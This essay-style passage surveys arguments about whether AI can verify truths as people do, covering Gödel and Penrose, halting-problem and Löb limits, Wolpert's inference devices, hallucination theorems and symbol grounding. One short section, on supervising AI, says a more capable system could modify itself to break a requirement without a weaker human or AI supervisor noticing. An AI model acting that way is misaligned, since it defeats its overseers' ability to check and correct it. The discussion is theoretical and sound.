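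Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine, but he did not think his theorems proved it. According to Wilfried Sieg, Gödel claimed as early as 1939 that machines can never replace mathematicians. Some philosophers doubt even the disjunction, and Avron (2020) lists half a dozen of them. One, George Boolos, thought it unclear what it would mean to say that a mind is a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

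Later logicians made Gödel's reasoning precise by writing down axioms for what an ideal mind can prove. The axioms state, among other things, that the mind proves only truths and can prove whatever follows from what it has proved. Cheng reports that William Reinhardt showed these axioms to be consistent with the mind being a machine. Timothy Carlson showed that the mind could even know that it was a machine. The axioms rule out only the mind knowing which machine it is. Similarly, people can know that they have some blood group without knowing which one.

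Penrose considers such an unknowable algorithm possible but far-fetched. It would have to answer mathematical questions far beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and our ancestors' survival never depended on answering such questions. He thinks it more likely that natural selection favoured a general, non-computational capacity for understanding. His doubt is reasonable for a specialised mathematical algorithm, but a general capacity to learn and reason could have evolved for the same reasons and still be computational.

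Penrose also argues that even if a trained robot were too complicated for anybody to understand, its makers would know the procedures that produced it and could use them to construct the formal system that matches its mathematics. Chalmers replies that a neural network does not divide into axioms and rules that people can inspect one by one. An equivalent formal system always exists, but its rules may be as complicated as the network itself. Knowing how engineers trained a network also does not show that everything it asserts is true. The developers of language models know their training procedures but cannot say in advance which answers will be wrong.

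### Penrose's argument of 1994

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose offered a new argument that does not require anyone to inspect F and see that it is sound. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that I am F, meaning that F captures every method of proof available to me.
2. I trust my methods of proof, so on this supposition F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with the extra statement "I am F". On the same supposition F′ is sound too, because adding a true statement to a sound system leaves it sound.
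4. G(F′) is therefore true, and F′ cannot prove it.
5. But I have just worked out that G(F′) is true by assuming that I am F, and F′ ought to be able to do the same.
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

Chalmers found this argument much more challenging than the earlier versions. As he words it, the argument begins with "I know that I am F" and would at least show that nobody could ever discover, even by studying the brain, that they were a particular system. Penrose insists that he needs only to suppose "I am F", which would give a stronger conclusion.

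Chalmers's objection, which he developed with Daryl McCullough, is that the trust in step 2 leads to a contradiction even without supposing that I am F. Diagonalisation yields a sentence S that is equivalent to "I do not believe S", where "believe" means to be completely certain. Consider a reasoner who accepts whatever follows from its beliefs and is aware of what it believes. If it believed S, it would believe that it did not believe S, but it would also be aware that it did, so its beliefs would be contradictory. Suppose it is also certain that its beliefs are never contradictory. It can then conclude that it does not believe S. But this conclusion is equivalent to S, so it now believes S, and its beliefs are contradictory. The argument applies whether or not the reasoner is a computer. Chalmers concludes that we may be consistent but cannot be completely certain of it.

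Penrose replies that a reasoner can trust itself if its assertions are limited. He imagines a being that asserts only true claims of the form "this computation never halts". Gödel sentences are equivalent to claims of this form, but the troublesome sentence S is not, so the being can privately trust all its assertions without contradiction. The example shows that self-trust is not always contradictory. But Penrose's argument also involves reasoning about whether I am F and whether F′ is sound, and he still needs consistent rules for that reasoning.

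Feferman, a logician who reviewed the book, noticed that Penrose uses "sound" in two senses. In the narrow sense, F is sound if every claim it proves of the same type as a Gödel sentence is true. This amounts to consistency and requires no general notion of truth. In the broad sense, F is sound if everything it proves about arithmetic is true. Alfred Tarski proved that no consistent system of this kind can define that notion of truth for itself. Feferman also found several technical mistakes in the book, but thought that correcting them would not change the main case. He himself considered a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, because mathematicians find proofs through insight and rules of thumb, not by listing all possible proofs until the right one turns up. Language models don't find proofs by listing them all either.

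The notion of truth is also the main issue in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (Koellner, 2018). Penrose's new argument needs a notion of truth that applies to statements which are themselves about truth. Without careful restrictions, such a notion leads to paradoxes like "this sentence is not true". Koellner examined the argument in DTK, a formal system with consistent rules for this kind of truth. According to Cheng, Penrose's argument fails in DTK, and the system can neither prove nor refute either half of Gödel's disjunction, even for statements of arithmetic alone. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* reports more generally that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formalisation of the argument. It also describes a theory in which Penrose's overall strategy works, but only by exploiting a feature that the paper itself treats as pathological.

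These results don't prove that the mind is a machine. Gödel hoped that solving the paradoxes would lead to a proof that it isn't one, and a future theory of truth might still provide that proof.

### What would follow if the argument succeeded

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* explains that a successful argument would refute "strong artificial intelligence", the view that people could in principle build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as humans. Such an argument would show that no single machine could prove everything that an ideal human could. But each of those truths would still be provable by some machine, because any true Gödel sentence is a theorem of some machine, if only of one that has it as an axiom. Turing had pointed out that a human can outdo only one machine at a time, because another machine may give the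 answer that the first one could not. Lucas accepted this and called the question that the machine cannot answer "rather niggling, even trivial". He wanted to show that minds and machines differ, not that minds are superior.

The argument might not apply to everything people could build. Lucas allowed that a sufficiently complex device might one day answer the Gödel question correctly. He would then say that its makers had created a mind and that it was no longer a machine in his sense. Penrose's argument is about computation. He expects the explanation of human understanding to come from a physical theory nobody has yet discovered, and has suggested that the relevant processes occur in microtubules, tiny structures inside cells. If he is right, a device that used the same physics might also escape the limit.

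Penrose argues that because mathematicians are physical objects, if they can do something that no computation can, the laws of physics must allow processes that no computer could simulate. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that everything a person says or does in a lifetime is finite, so some program could reproduce it. Penrose answered that such a program would need an impossibly large store of prepared answers, and that someone with real understanding would have to supply the right ones. This dispute is about how brains work, not about which physical claims a machine can check.

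The argument needs a further premise to show that humans can verify truths about the world that AI systems cannot. The premise could be that establishing some claim about the world requires proving a Gödel sentence, or that whatever lets people see that Gödel sentences are true is also necessary for observation and experiment. Gödel's theorems support neither premise. A machine that cannot prove its own Gödel sentence can still use a camera to find out whether there is milk in the fridge.

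Perhaps the nearest physical counterpart of such a sentence is the claim that a computer searching F for a contradiction will never find one. If no contradiction turns up within a million steps, or any other fixed number, F can prove this by calculation. F cannot prove that an endless search will find none, but no human could watch such a search to the end either.

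## Later impossibility theorems and whom they bind

Gödel's theorems are about proofs. Alan Turing obtained a similar result about whether computer programs halt or run forever, and several later authors have built on it to argue for limits on AI. A program that counts down from ten halts, but a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes halts only if such a number exists. Anyone who could predict whether the second program halts would therefore settle Goldbach's conjecture.

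The halting problem is to find one procedure that determines, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually halts. Turing proved that no such procedure exists. Suppose a program H could do it. A programmer could then write a program D that reads the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program halts when given its own text as input. D runs forever if H predicts halting, and halts if H predicts running forever. So when D is given its own text, H's prediction about D is wrong.

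Procedures can still correctly decide whether many programs halt, and running a program that halts will eventually confirm that it does. The theorem applies to any fixed procedure, including one that a person carries out with pencil and paper. It would show a difference between humans and machines only if humans could decide every case, and nobody has shown that they can.

### Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem

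Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, used similar reasoning to prove a theorem that does mention humans. It states that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. They define the three terms as follows:

- An accurate system never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know" to any question.
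- A group of people trusts a system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate. The assumption may rest on proof, on testing or on both, and it may be mistaken.
- A system has human-level reasoning if it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

Their first task is to say whether a program is "well-behaved", which means that it halts on every input. The simplest version of the proof concerns an AI system A that always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program, here called G, that works like this:

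1. Run A on the question of whether G is well-behaved.
2. If A answers "well-behaved", run forever.
3. If A answers anything else, stop.

If A answered "well-behaved", G would run forever and the answer would be false. If A answered "not well-behaved", G would stop and the answer would again be false. An accurate A must therefore answer "don't know", and G stops. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can follow this reasoning to conclude that G is well-behaved, and so provably solve a problem that A cannot.

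The full proof also covers systems that answer partly at random or sometimes never finish. In this version, G receives a program P and a record T of a supposed run of A on P. G checks that A could have taken every step in T. If the record is invalid or does not end with the verdict "well-behaved", G stops. Otherwise, G runs P on the inputs P and T and puts "Not" in front of the result. If A is accurate, P is well-behaved whenever G runs it, so G halts on every input.

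But an accurate A cannot classify G as well-behaved. If it did, there would be a record of that run. Given its own text and this record, G would have to output the word "Not" followed by its own output. No finite output can equal "Not" followed by itself, so G would never finish and A would be wrong. A randomised system would be inaccurate if it had even a tiny chance of classifying G this way, because one possible record is enough to make G run forever.

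### Plans, networks and calibrated systems

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the theorem to planning, the task of finding moves that lead from a starting position to a goal. They turn a program's run into a planning problem in which each state of the computer is a position, each step is a move, and halting is the goal. Their program halts if A outputs that it will never halt, and otherwise runs forever. An accurate A cannot output this, because the program would then halt, so the program runs forever and no plan reaches the goal. People who trust A to be accurate can prove in a few lines that no plan exists, while A has to output "don't know".

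Planning problems of this kind can have infinitely many positions. A similar limit applies to finite networks, where the question is whether a path connects two points. For any size T, there is a network of that size for which an accurate A must answer "don't know" unless it runs for almost T steps. The people who trust A have a proof that no path exists, and its length does not grow with T. A could also settle the question by searching the whole network, so the result limits only how quickly A can answer.

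In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice generalised Turing's result from halting to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Panigrahy and Sharan extend their theorem in much the same way, to properties such as whether a program ever enters a harmful state. This version assumes that A always finishes and does not itself enter harmful states while checking.

They also relax the demand for perfect accuracy. Suppose A answers "halts" with some probability p when asked about a program. They call A calibrated if the program's actual probability of halting is within 0.25 of p whenever p is above zero, and if the same holds for the answer "does not halt". Their program estimates p by repeatedly asking A whether the program itself will halt. It then runs forever if p seems to be above one half and stops if p seems to be below.

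If p is above one half, the program halts at most 1% of the time, and if p is between zero and one half, it halts at least 99% of the time. In both cases, A is off by more than 0.49. If p is exactly one half, the estimation usually never ends, so the program halts at most 10% of the time and A is off by at least 0.4. A can stay calibrated only by never answering "halts", although the program then halts at least 99% of the time.

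### What the theorem shows about humans and machines

Panigrahy and Sharan say their aim differs from that of Lucas and Penrose. They point out that human reasoning is error-prone and limited in resources, and they do not claim that it surpasses every AI system. Putnam's objection that Lucas had to assume consistency does not apply to their theorem, because it is about people who already assume that A is accurate.

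Such people have verified that G halts only if they have good grounds for assuming that A is accurate. If they would trust A whether or not it was accurate, they would reach the same conclusion about G even when that conclusion was false. In the simplest version they do not need to trust A, because they can run G and watch it stop, which takes barely longer than running A. In the full version G has infinitely many inputs, so they cannot test them all and the proof has to rely on A's accuracy.

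The paper considers a successor to A that engineers train to solve G, and argues that a new version of G, built around the successor, would defeat it too. It does not discuss a separate machine B that simply assumes that A is accurate, but such a machine could do what these people do. The paper's proof is a short derivation from that assumption, and B can carry it out as well as a person can. Since G never consults B, B's answer does not change what G does. B has a troublesome program of its own, which a third machine could certify.

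For each of these programs, some AI system can therefore handle it, so the theorem does not establish a limit on AI systems in general. The definition of human-level reasoning obscures this because it compares a single system with every human who has a proof. A single person would also fail if compared with every AI system in this way.

Suppose a program asks a woman called Alice whether it will stop and gives her an hour to reply. It runs forever if she types "yes" and stops otherwise. If Alice never makes a false claim, she cannot type "yes", so the program stops. Bob or a machine can say in advance that it will stop, if they assume Alice is accurate. The full proof is harder to apply to Alice because it needs a complete description of the steps her reasoning could take. Nobody has such a description, and Penrose would deny that a program could contain one.

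Alice may know that the program will stop, and she can tell Bob so as long as she doesn't type it. Similarly, A could report the right answer through a second output that G does not consult. At least in the simplest version, A can work out the right answer but cannot give it through the output that G consults.

The paper describes its theorem as a worst-case result and says that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Allowing A a few errors would not help it with G, which does the opposite of what A predicts, but it would undermine the human's proof. If people know only that 99.99% of A's answers are right, they cannot rule out that A will call G well-behaved and that G will run forever. They then have no provably correct solution for G that A fails to match. The version for calibrated systems tolerates larger errors, but A must stay within the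 tolerance on every program, including one designed to defeat it. Human experts meet neither this standard nor the stricter one of making no errors.

### Why a system cannot assume its own accuracy

Even if people can assume that A is accurate, A cannot solve G by assuming the same. If A concluded from this assumption that G was well-behaved and said so, G would run forever and the assumption would be false. In 1955, the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem which shows that the problem is not limited to G. Informally, as Brcic and Yampolskiy put it in *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a consistent formal system cannot, in general, prove its own soundness.

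Let F be a formal system with enough arithmetic, and let S be any statement in its language. According to Löb's theorem, F can prove "if F proves S, then S" only if it can prove S itself. A system that could confirm its own proofs in this way for every statement would therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if F proves L, then S". It has four steps:

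1. If F proves L, it can also check that proof and so prove "F proves L". From this and L it can derive S. F can reproduce this reasoning, so it proves "if F proves L, then F proves S".
2. Suppose that F vouches for its proofs of S, so that it also proves "if F proves S, then S".
3. F can combine these two results into "if F proves L, then S". But this is equivalent to L, so F has now proved L.
4. By the reasoning in step 1, F can therefore prove S.

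Löb's theorem does not prevent F from being sound, or a different system from proving that F is sound. It also does not rule out evidence that falls short of proof. A language model with access to records could compare thousands of its past answers with the facts and conclude that it is usually right, as a person might.

The theorem applies to humans if human reasoning follows the rules of a formal system, which Penrose denies. But Chalmers and McCullough's argument about self-trust leads to a similar conclusion without that premise, for any reasoner that accepts whatever follows from its beliefs. People and language models often fail to notice what follows from their beliefs. That may keep them from reaching a contradiction, but it does not let them prove their own accuracy.

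### Wolpert's inference devices

In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) derived limits that do not depend on how anyone or anything computes. Wolpert defines an inference device as anything that can be set up to answer yes-or-no questions about the universe, whether by observing, predicting or remembering. One example is an instrument together with the scientist who reads it. The scientist's brain counts as part of the device because the answer ends up there.

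Let U be the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. A device consists of two functions on U. For each history u, X(u) is the device's setup and Y(u) is its conclusion, which is 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". The device can infer a quantity if, for each possible value, some setup guarantees that the device correctly answers whether the quantity has that value.

No device can infer everything. The proof uses the question "Is this device's conclusion 'no'?", to which the right answer is always the opposite of what the device concludes.

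Wolpert also gives an example set in a deterministic universe. In some possible states of the universe today, a certain computer displays "yes", and the laws of physics determine the set of states these lead to tomorrow. Someone asks the computer whether tomorrow's state will lie outside that set. If it displays "yes", tomorrow's state will lie inside the set, and if it displays "no", tomorrow's state will lie outside, so the computer is wrong either way. This is true even if somebody has programmed the right answer into it, and even if it can solve problems that no Turing machine can. Wolpert concludes that Laplace was wrong, in a limited sense, to claim that perfect knowledge of the present would let someone predict the future without error.

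In another theorem, Wolpert proves that two devices cannot infer each other's conclusions if they are distinguishable, meaning that the setup of one never restricts the setup of the other. If they could, somebody could set up the first to answer whether the second concludes "yes", so that Y<sub>1</sub> = Y<sub>2</sub>, and set up the second to answer whether the first concludes "no", so that Y<sub>2</sub> = −Y<sub>1</sub>. Neither setup rules out the other, so some history contains both. In that history Y<sub>1</sub> = Y<sub>2</sub> = −Y<sub>1</sub>, which is impossible because Y<sub>1</sub> is either 1 or −1.

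One device strongly infers another if it can force the second into any setup and still infer the second's conclusion. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) restates Wolpert's result that no two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not they are distinguishable.

Allowing mistakes weakens these limits but does not remove them. Wolpert measures accuracy on a scale where 1 means always right and 0 means no better than a coin flip. If two devices each have two equally likely setups, chosen independently, the product of their accuracies in inferring each other is at most one quarter. Both devices can reach an accuracy of one half, for example, if each always answers one of its two questions correctly and guesses at the other, so that it is right three times in four.

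Wolpert's result about checking is the closest to verification. For every checker, there is a device whose answers it cannot reliably judge. One such device copies the checker's conclusion but uses it to answer a different question. If the checker says "no", meaning the device is wrong, the device also says "no", but to the question "Did the checker say yes?", so the device is right and the checker has misjudged it. If the checker says "yes", meaning the device is right, the device also says "yes", but to the question "Did the checker say no?", so the device is wrong and the checker has misjudged it again.

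These theorems apply to people as much as to machines. Wolpert's first example of a device includes a scientist, and his second consists of hardware alone. When only one of two devices can infer the other, the theorem does not determine whether that one is a human or a machine. Humans would be exempt if their conclusions were not states of the universe. The new physics that Penrose hopes for would not exempt them, because Wolpert's results hold whatever the laws of physics are.

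Wolpert also proves that for every quantity, some device can infer it, so the impossibility theorems do not identify a truth that no device can infer. However, the definition allows devices that nobody could build, so the proof does not show that engineers could construct a machine to answer any given question.

### Why every language model is wrong about something

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) concluded that no method of training can stop language models from making false statements. They treat a model as a program that learns from questions paired with their correct answers and always gives an answer. A ground truth function f assigns one correct answer to every question. By their definition, a model hallucinates with respect to f if, however many examples of f it has seen, it gets at least one question wrong.

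The proof lists the versions of the model that exist after different amounts of training and chooses the correct answers to contradict them. With yes-or-no questions, it might begin like this:

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 0 | **yes** | no | no |
| Version 1 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Version 2 | no | no | **no** |
| Correct answer | no | no | yes |

Each correct answer is the opposite of the one in bold, so every version is wrong about at least one question. With longer answers, a similar construction makes every version wrong about infinitely many questions. The function f is computable because a program can run the versions of the model and pick answers that differ from theirs.

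Xu and colleagues apply the same idea to putting items in order. The model learns how the first few items are ordered and has to say which of the next two comes first. The construction then puts those two in the opposite order to the model's answer. Since the examples fit either order, a person would have to guess too, and could be wrong.

Xu and colleagues prove that for every language model there is some possible ground truth about which it is wrong. It follows that no model can learn every computable function from examples alone. They conclude that language models must also hallucinate in the real world, because the formal world of the proof is part of it. That does not follow, because nobody has arranged the facts of the real world to contradict a particular model. They also prove that if a program can list all the functions in some collection, then some model can learn any of them without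 error from a finite number of examples.

The theorem also gives no error rate, whereas the bound on base models by Kalai and colleagues does. In response, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) distinguishes whether errors occur from how probable they are. Suppose only one in a million of the questions people ask is longer than a book. A model that answered every shorter question correctly and every longer one incorrectly would get infinitely many possible questions wrong, but only one in a million of those people ask.

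Xu and colleagues note that their theorem does not apply to a model that can use databases or tools, because such a model does not learn about f only from examples. It also does not apply to a model that never answers. They infer that a model cannot eliminate its errors by reflecting on its own answers, and that combining several models does not help, since the combination is another model. The theorem thus supports at most an architectural limit on models that learn only from examples.

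They also tested models such as Llama 3 and GPT-4 between December 2023 and May 2024. One task was to list every string of a given length made up of the letters a and b. All the models failed as the strings became longer, and they struggled even with short answers. The 128 strings of seven letters total 896 characters, and a model that can run code could print them with a few lines of code. There are about a trillion strings of forty letters, and no person could write them all out either.

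The proof also applies to people, since anyone could record a person's answers and define the correct ones to be different. If human thought were not computable, the resulting ground truth might not be computable either. The theorem would then not hold for humans if they could learn every computable function from examples. Nobody has shown that people can do this, and it is a much stronger claim than saying that human thought is not computable.

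### Who checks the checker?

In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy (2016) starts from the worry that anyone who checks a proof can make a mistake, so each checker should be checked by another. Using a proof assistant does not end this regress, because its code and the computer that runs it may contain errors. Nor does using a checker that verifies itself, because an error could make it declare itself correct. Yampolskiy concludes that no chain of checks can make it certain that a proof is correct, though adding checks makes it more probable.

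Suppose that 1,000 flawed proofs go through two checks, and that each check independently misses one flaw in twenty. The first lets about fifty flawed proofs through, and the second lets through two or three of those. Further checks would reduce the expected number but never to zero, whether people or machines do the checking.

Yampolskiy applies the limits on verification to humans too. A chain of verifiers typically ends with a single person, whose internal workings nobody can verify with current technology, and perhaps not even in principle. He cites an estimate that at least a third of mathematical publications contain errors. People generally believe that mechanical proof checkers are more accurate than mathematicians, and they can handle proofs too long for anyone to read, including one of 200 terabytes. However, Yampolskiy also quotes mathematicians who think humans are poor at checking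 formal steps but good at noticing weaknesses in a proof.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies the regress to AI systems that supervise other AI systems. Reasoning like Rice's shows that no procedure can determine, for every highly capable system, whether it will keep meeting a given requirement as it modifies itself. Adding another AI system as a supervisor raises the same question about the supervisor, so the last supervisor in any finite chain is uncertified.

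The paper's result also applies to human supervisors. If the supervisor is strictly weaker than the system, the system can change itself in a way that breaks the requirement without the supervisor noticing. This is a reason to worry about people supervising more capable AI, and it gives people no advantage as verifiers. The result does not rule out proving that some systems meet the requirement, and people can insist on a system that is easier to check, as Christiano suggested.

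In their survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy classify Turing's, Rice's, Löb's and Wolpert's theorems, along with the regress, as limits on deduction. They conclude that such limits rule out 100% guarantees of security. They also assume that intelligent behaviour which achieves its goals is computable. If so, the limits on computation apply to humans as well.

The regress separates humans from AI only if some human judgements need no further check and no machine can make judgements of that kind. Perhaps an ideal mathematician could make them, but real mathematicians sometimes accept flawed proofs, as they did with Kempe's.

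## The argument that AI has no contact with the world

Most people who doubt that AI can establish truths are not thinking of Gödel or the halting problem. Their worry is that an AI system has only read about rain, milk and illness, whereas people have been wet, thirsty and ill. As an argument about verification, this runs as follows:

1. Verifying a claim about the world requires contact with what the claim is about.
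2. AI systems handle only symbols, or data that derive from human reports.
3. AI systems can therefore match what people say about the world, but cannot check it.

The argument works only if verification requires contact and AI systems lack it, in the same sense of "contact". The word could mean only that the state of the thing affects the result, as the milk in a fridge affects what a person sees on opening the door. Verification requires contact in this sense by definition, but a camera has it too. "Contact" could also mean something more, such as bodily experience of the thing. AI systems may well lack that, but anyone making the argument would then have to show that people need it to check a claim.

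### Symbols that lead only to other symbols

The argument grew out of a question about meaning. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols in a computer program could have meaning of their own, rather than meaning that is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. A reader who knows no Chinese can look up a word, but the definition only gives more words to look up, so the reader never learns what any of them refer to.

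Harnad had in mind programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) gives the example of SHRDLU, a 1968 program that obeyed typed commands to move blocks around in a virtual world. The words "red" and "block" matched features of that world because the programmer had written the match into the code. The original problem is a limit of this architecture, and Harnad proposed overcoming it with a hybrid system that would attach category names to sensory representations and build its other symbols on those names.

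Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), applied the problem to language models. They use "form" for the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation that pairs expressions with the intentions speakers can use them to convey, and understanding as the step from the expression to the intention. Those intentions usually concern something outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open. A model trained only on form is given only the expression in each pair, so they conclude that it cannot learn the relation, however much text it trains on.

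Bender and Koller's best-known illustration involves an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and chat through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at spotting patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day O cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well, because a reply only has to fit the conversation. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, O can offer only vague praise. Then a bear chases A, who has a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and O cannot help. When Bender and Koller gave the bear question to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, it generated the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

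Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears. This suggests that text contains more usable information about sticks and bears than the story allows, but it doesn't refute Bender and Koller, whose argument covers only models trained purely on form. They accept that a model could learn some meaning from photographs paired with text, or from records of whether a conversation succeeded. Computer code can also help if it includes tests that pair inputs with expected outputs and developers have equipped the model to use them. Developers now train chatbots on human ratings and checkable tasks as well as text, and often on images, so few leading systems are in O's position.

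Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that even some text-only models can have meaningful internal states. They distinguish five things that writers have called grounding, and think the one that matters here is referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it stands for. They argue that training on human feedback can give a text-only model the right kind of causal history for this connection, and that images or a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. They do not claim that such a model knows anything or has any conception of truth.

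O could understand its words and still be unable to verify claims made with them. Suppose O had grown up in a rock pool on A's beach and knew exactly what coconuts were. O still could not tell from the sea floor whether one had fallen that morning. A smoke alarm understands nothing, but it can check whether there is smoke. It can check only that claim, because engineers matched its sensor to the claim in advance. A system that had to check whatever people asked would need to work out for itself what counted as evidence, which would require a dependable link between the word "coconut" and coconuts. Failing to learn meaning is therefore different from failing to verify, though it could cause a failure to verify.

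### Thinking without senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) examines the broader claim that language models cannot think because they have no senses. He denies that thinking requires senses, and imagines a "pure thinker" that has never been able to see, hear, feel or even form mental images. It might begin by judging that one plus one is two and go on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna described a similar case, a man created fully formed in mid-air with his eyes covered and his limbs held apart so that they cannot touch. Avicenna thought that this man would still affirm his own existence. The man is not quite a pure thinker, because he can see in principle.

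A pure thinker, a being that can think but has no senses, seems conceivable, so Chalmers looks for a hidden reason why it might be impossible. One candidate is the theory that all concepts consist partly of sensory experience. He finds this plausible for the concept of red but not for the concept of two, and he thinks evidence about human concepts would not rule out a different kind of mind. He calls his case a brisk overview rather than a decisive argument. He also accepts that a pure thinker could not fully grasp what "red", "painful" or "loud" means, or pick out an object in front of it as "that one". Its thoughts about the outside world would mostly concern structure, for example that there are three quantities related by a certain law.

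Chalmers says he is asking what a pure thinker could think, not what it would be justified in believing. Verification depends on justification, so the lack of senses limits what a pure thinker can verify much more than what it can think. It could verify that a number is prime, but it could only wonder whether there was milk in a fridge. Chalmers suggests that if it could observe its own thoughts, it might develop a small empirical science of them, but it would still have no evidence about the fridge.

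Chalmers next imagines a "thinker/talker" whose only contact with the world is sending and receiving messages. It could learn history and scientific laws from what people told it, as people do from one another. It could also notice patterns in the messages and form theories about the world that produced them. Chalmers points out that words also link the system causally to things. For example, the name "Obama" reaches it through a chain of speakers and writers that began with Obama.

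People verify many claims from such traces. For centuries, popes appealed to the Donation of Constantine, a document in which a fourth-century Roman emperor supposedly gave them authority over the western empire. In 1440 the scholar Lorenzo Valla showed that it was a forgery, partly by pointing out that it used Latin terms in ways nobody did in Constantine's time. Valla knew fourth-century Latin only from other texts. A model with nothing but text could make the same comparison, and the result would depend on when the forger wrote. A reader who has only human reports can therefore check some of them against others, but cannot check a claim that no existing text bears on, such as the one about this morning's milk.

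Chalmers also mentions evidence that image input helps surprisingly little with questions put in words. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with and without it on standardised exams, and the two versions usually scored about the same. This is relevant to whether a text-only model can reason about the world, but much less relevant to verification, because an exam paper contains everything the candidate needs to look at, whereas checking what is in a closed fridge requires opening it.

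### Seven differences between people and language models

Quattrociocchi and colleagues give the fullest recent version of the argument. They divide human judgement into seven stages, from taking in information to reaching a verdict, and claim that at each stage a language model does something different, though it can look similar to an observer.

| Difference | What people bring to a judgement | What language models have instead |
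|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Perception, a body and a social setting | Text, from which they reconstruct meaning |
| Parsing | A grasp of whole situations | A mechanical division of text into tokens |
| Experience | Memories, intuitive physics and psychology, learned concepts | Statistical associations |
| Motivation | Emotions, goals and values | No aims of their own |
| Causality | Causal models and reasoning about what would have happened otherwise | Correlations |
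| Metacognition | A sense of their own uncertainty, and the ability to withhold judgement | No monitor of uncertainty, and a need to produce an answer |
| Value | Identity, morality and a stake in the outcome | Probabilities of the next token |

The term "Epistemia" describes a condition in which plausible wording takes the place of evaluating a claim, so users feel they know something although nobody has evaluated it. A search engine used to return a list of documents, and users had to decide which ones to believe. A chatbot returns one finished answer, which makes that step easy to skip.

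Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that neither retrieval, which supplies the model with documents, nor tool use solves the problem, because neither gives the model beliefs, understanding or accountability. These additions may even worsen Epistemia by making answers more persuasive while leaving it unclear who is responsible for them. They also consider image and sound input insufficient, because the model receives it already processed and without bodily exploration.

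They also say that these additions can reduce some kinds of error, but that Epistemia persists even when a system's answers are accurate and its confidence is well calibrated. Epistemia is therefore a poor basis for the claim that AI cannot verify, because verification depends on how a system's answers relate to the facts, not on what the user does with them. It can still harm the user, because somebody who accepts a correct answer without seeing any evidence is badly placed to notice when the next answer is wrong. The same is true of somebody who looks things up in an encyclopaedia and never checks its references.

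### A reply from Cabitza and Colombo

Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept the warning but object to the comparison behind it. It compares a person who has a body, colleagues, instruments and institutions with a model that lacks the retrieval, tools, interfaces and users that normally surround it. They argue that this choice creates much of the gap that Quattrociocchi and colleagues report.

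One of Quattrociocchi and colleagues' examples gives the person more information than the model. They say a model that reads the transcript of a quarrel may take "say that again and see what happens" as a neutral remark, while a person would notice the tense voice and how close the speakers were standing. Only the person in this example is in the room. A fair test would give both of them the transcript or both of them a recording.

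Cabitza and Colombo also think that the comparison makes people look better than they are. People often infer causes from mere correlations, express too much confidence and make up their minds when they should wait. Scientists deal with these faults more through written records, replication and adversarial review than through individual excellence. They also rely on devices that understand nothing. A telescope does not perceive, and a statistical procedure does not grasp what its variables stand for, but both do indispensable work because people have settled what goes into them, how to check them and who interprets the results.

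From this point of view, retrieval can make a large difference. Cabitza and Colombo describe a clinician who asks a general-purpose language model a question. A second clinician uses the same model in a system that finds the relevant passages of an accredited guideline, displays them separately from the model's summary and shows where sources conflict. This clinician must also check and sign each statement before it enters the patient's record. The model generates text in the same way in both cases, but the second arrangement provides many more opportunities to catch errors.

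The example is only an illustration, so it provides no error rates. It also leaves the final check to a human, and Cabitza and Colombo hold that understanding, commitment and responsibility belong to people and institutions. Their reply therefore shows that the original comparison was unfair, but not that an AI system can verify anything without people. However, their account of reliability doesn't require the checker to be human. If a second program compared every statement with the guideline and caught as many errors as the clinician, the record would be just as accurate, although someone would still have to be responsible for the remaining mistakes.

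### Which differences affect reliability

When a robot looks into a fridge and reports that there is milk, its error rates determine whether it can verify the claim. Failing to understand what milk is matters to verification when it causes errors, and responsibility for mistakes matters when fear of blame makes somebody check more carefully. Researchers can test several of the seven differences because they predict particular errors.

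The claim about causality predicts that language models will mistake correlations for causes. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite experiments in which models did much worse on questions about unfamiliar or hypothetical causal relationships. That is evidence against trusting a model's causal hunches, but researchers testing a drug don't rely on their own hunches either. A randomised trial can show whether the drug has an effect even to somebody with no idea how it works, and an AI system that could assign treatments and read the results could use the same procedure.

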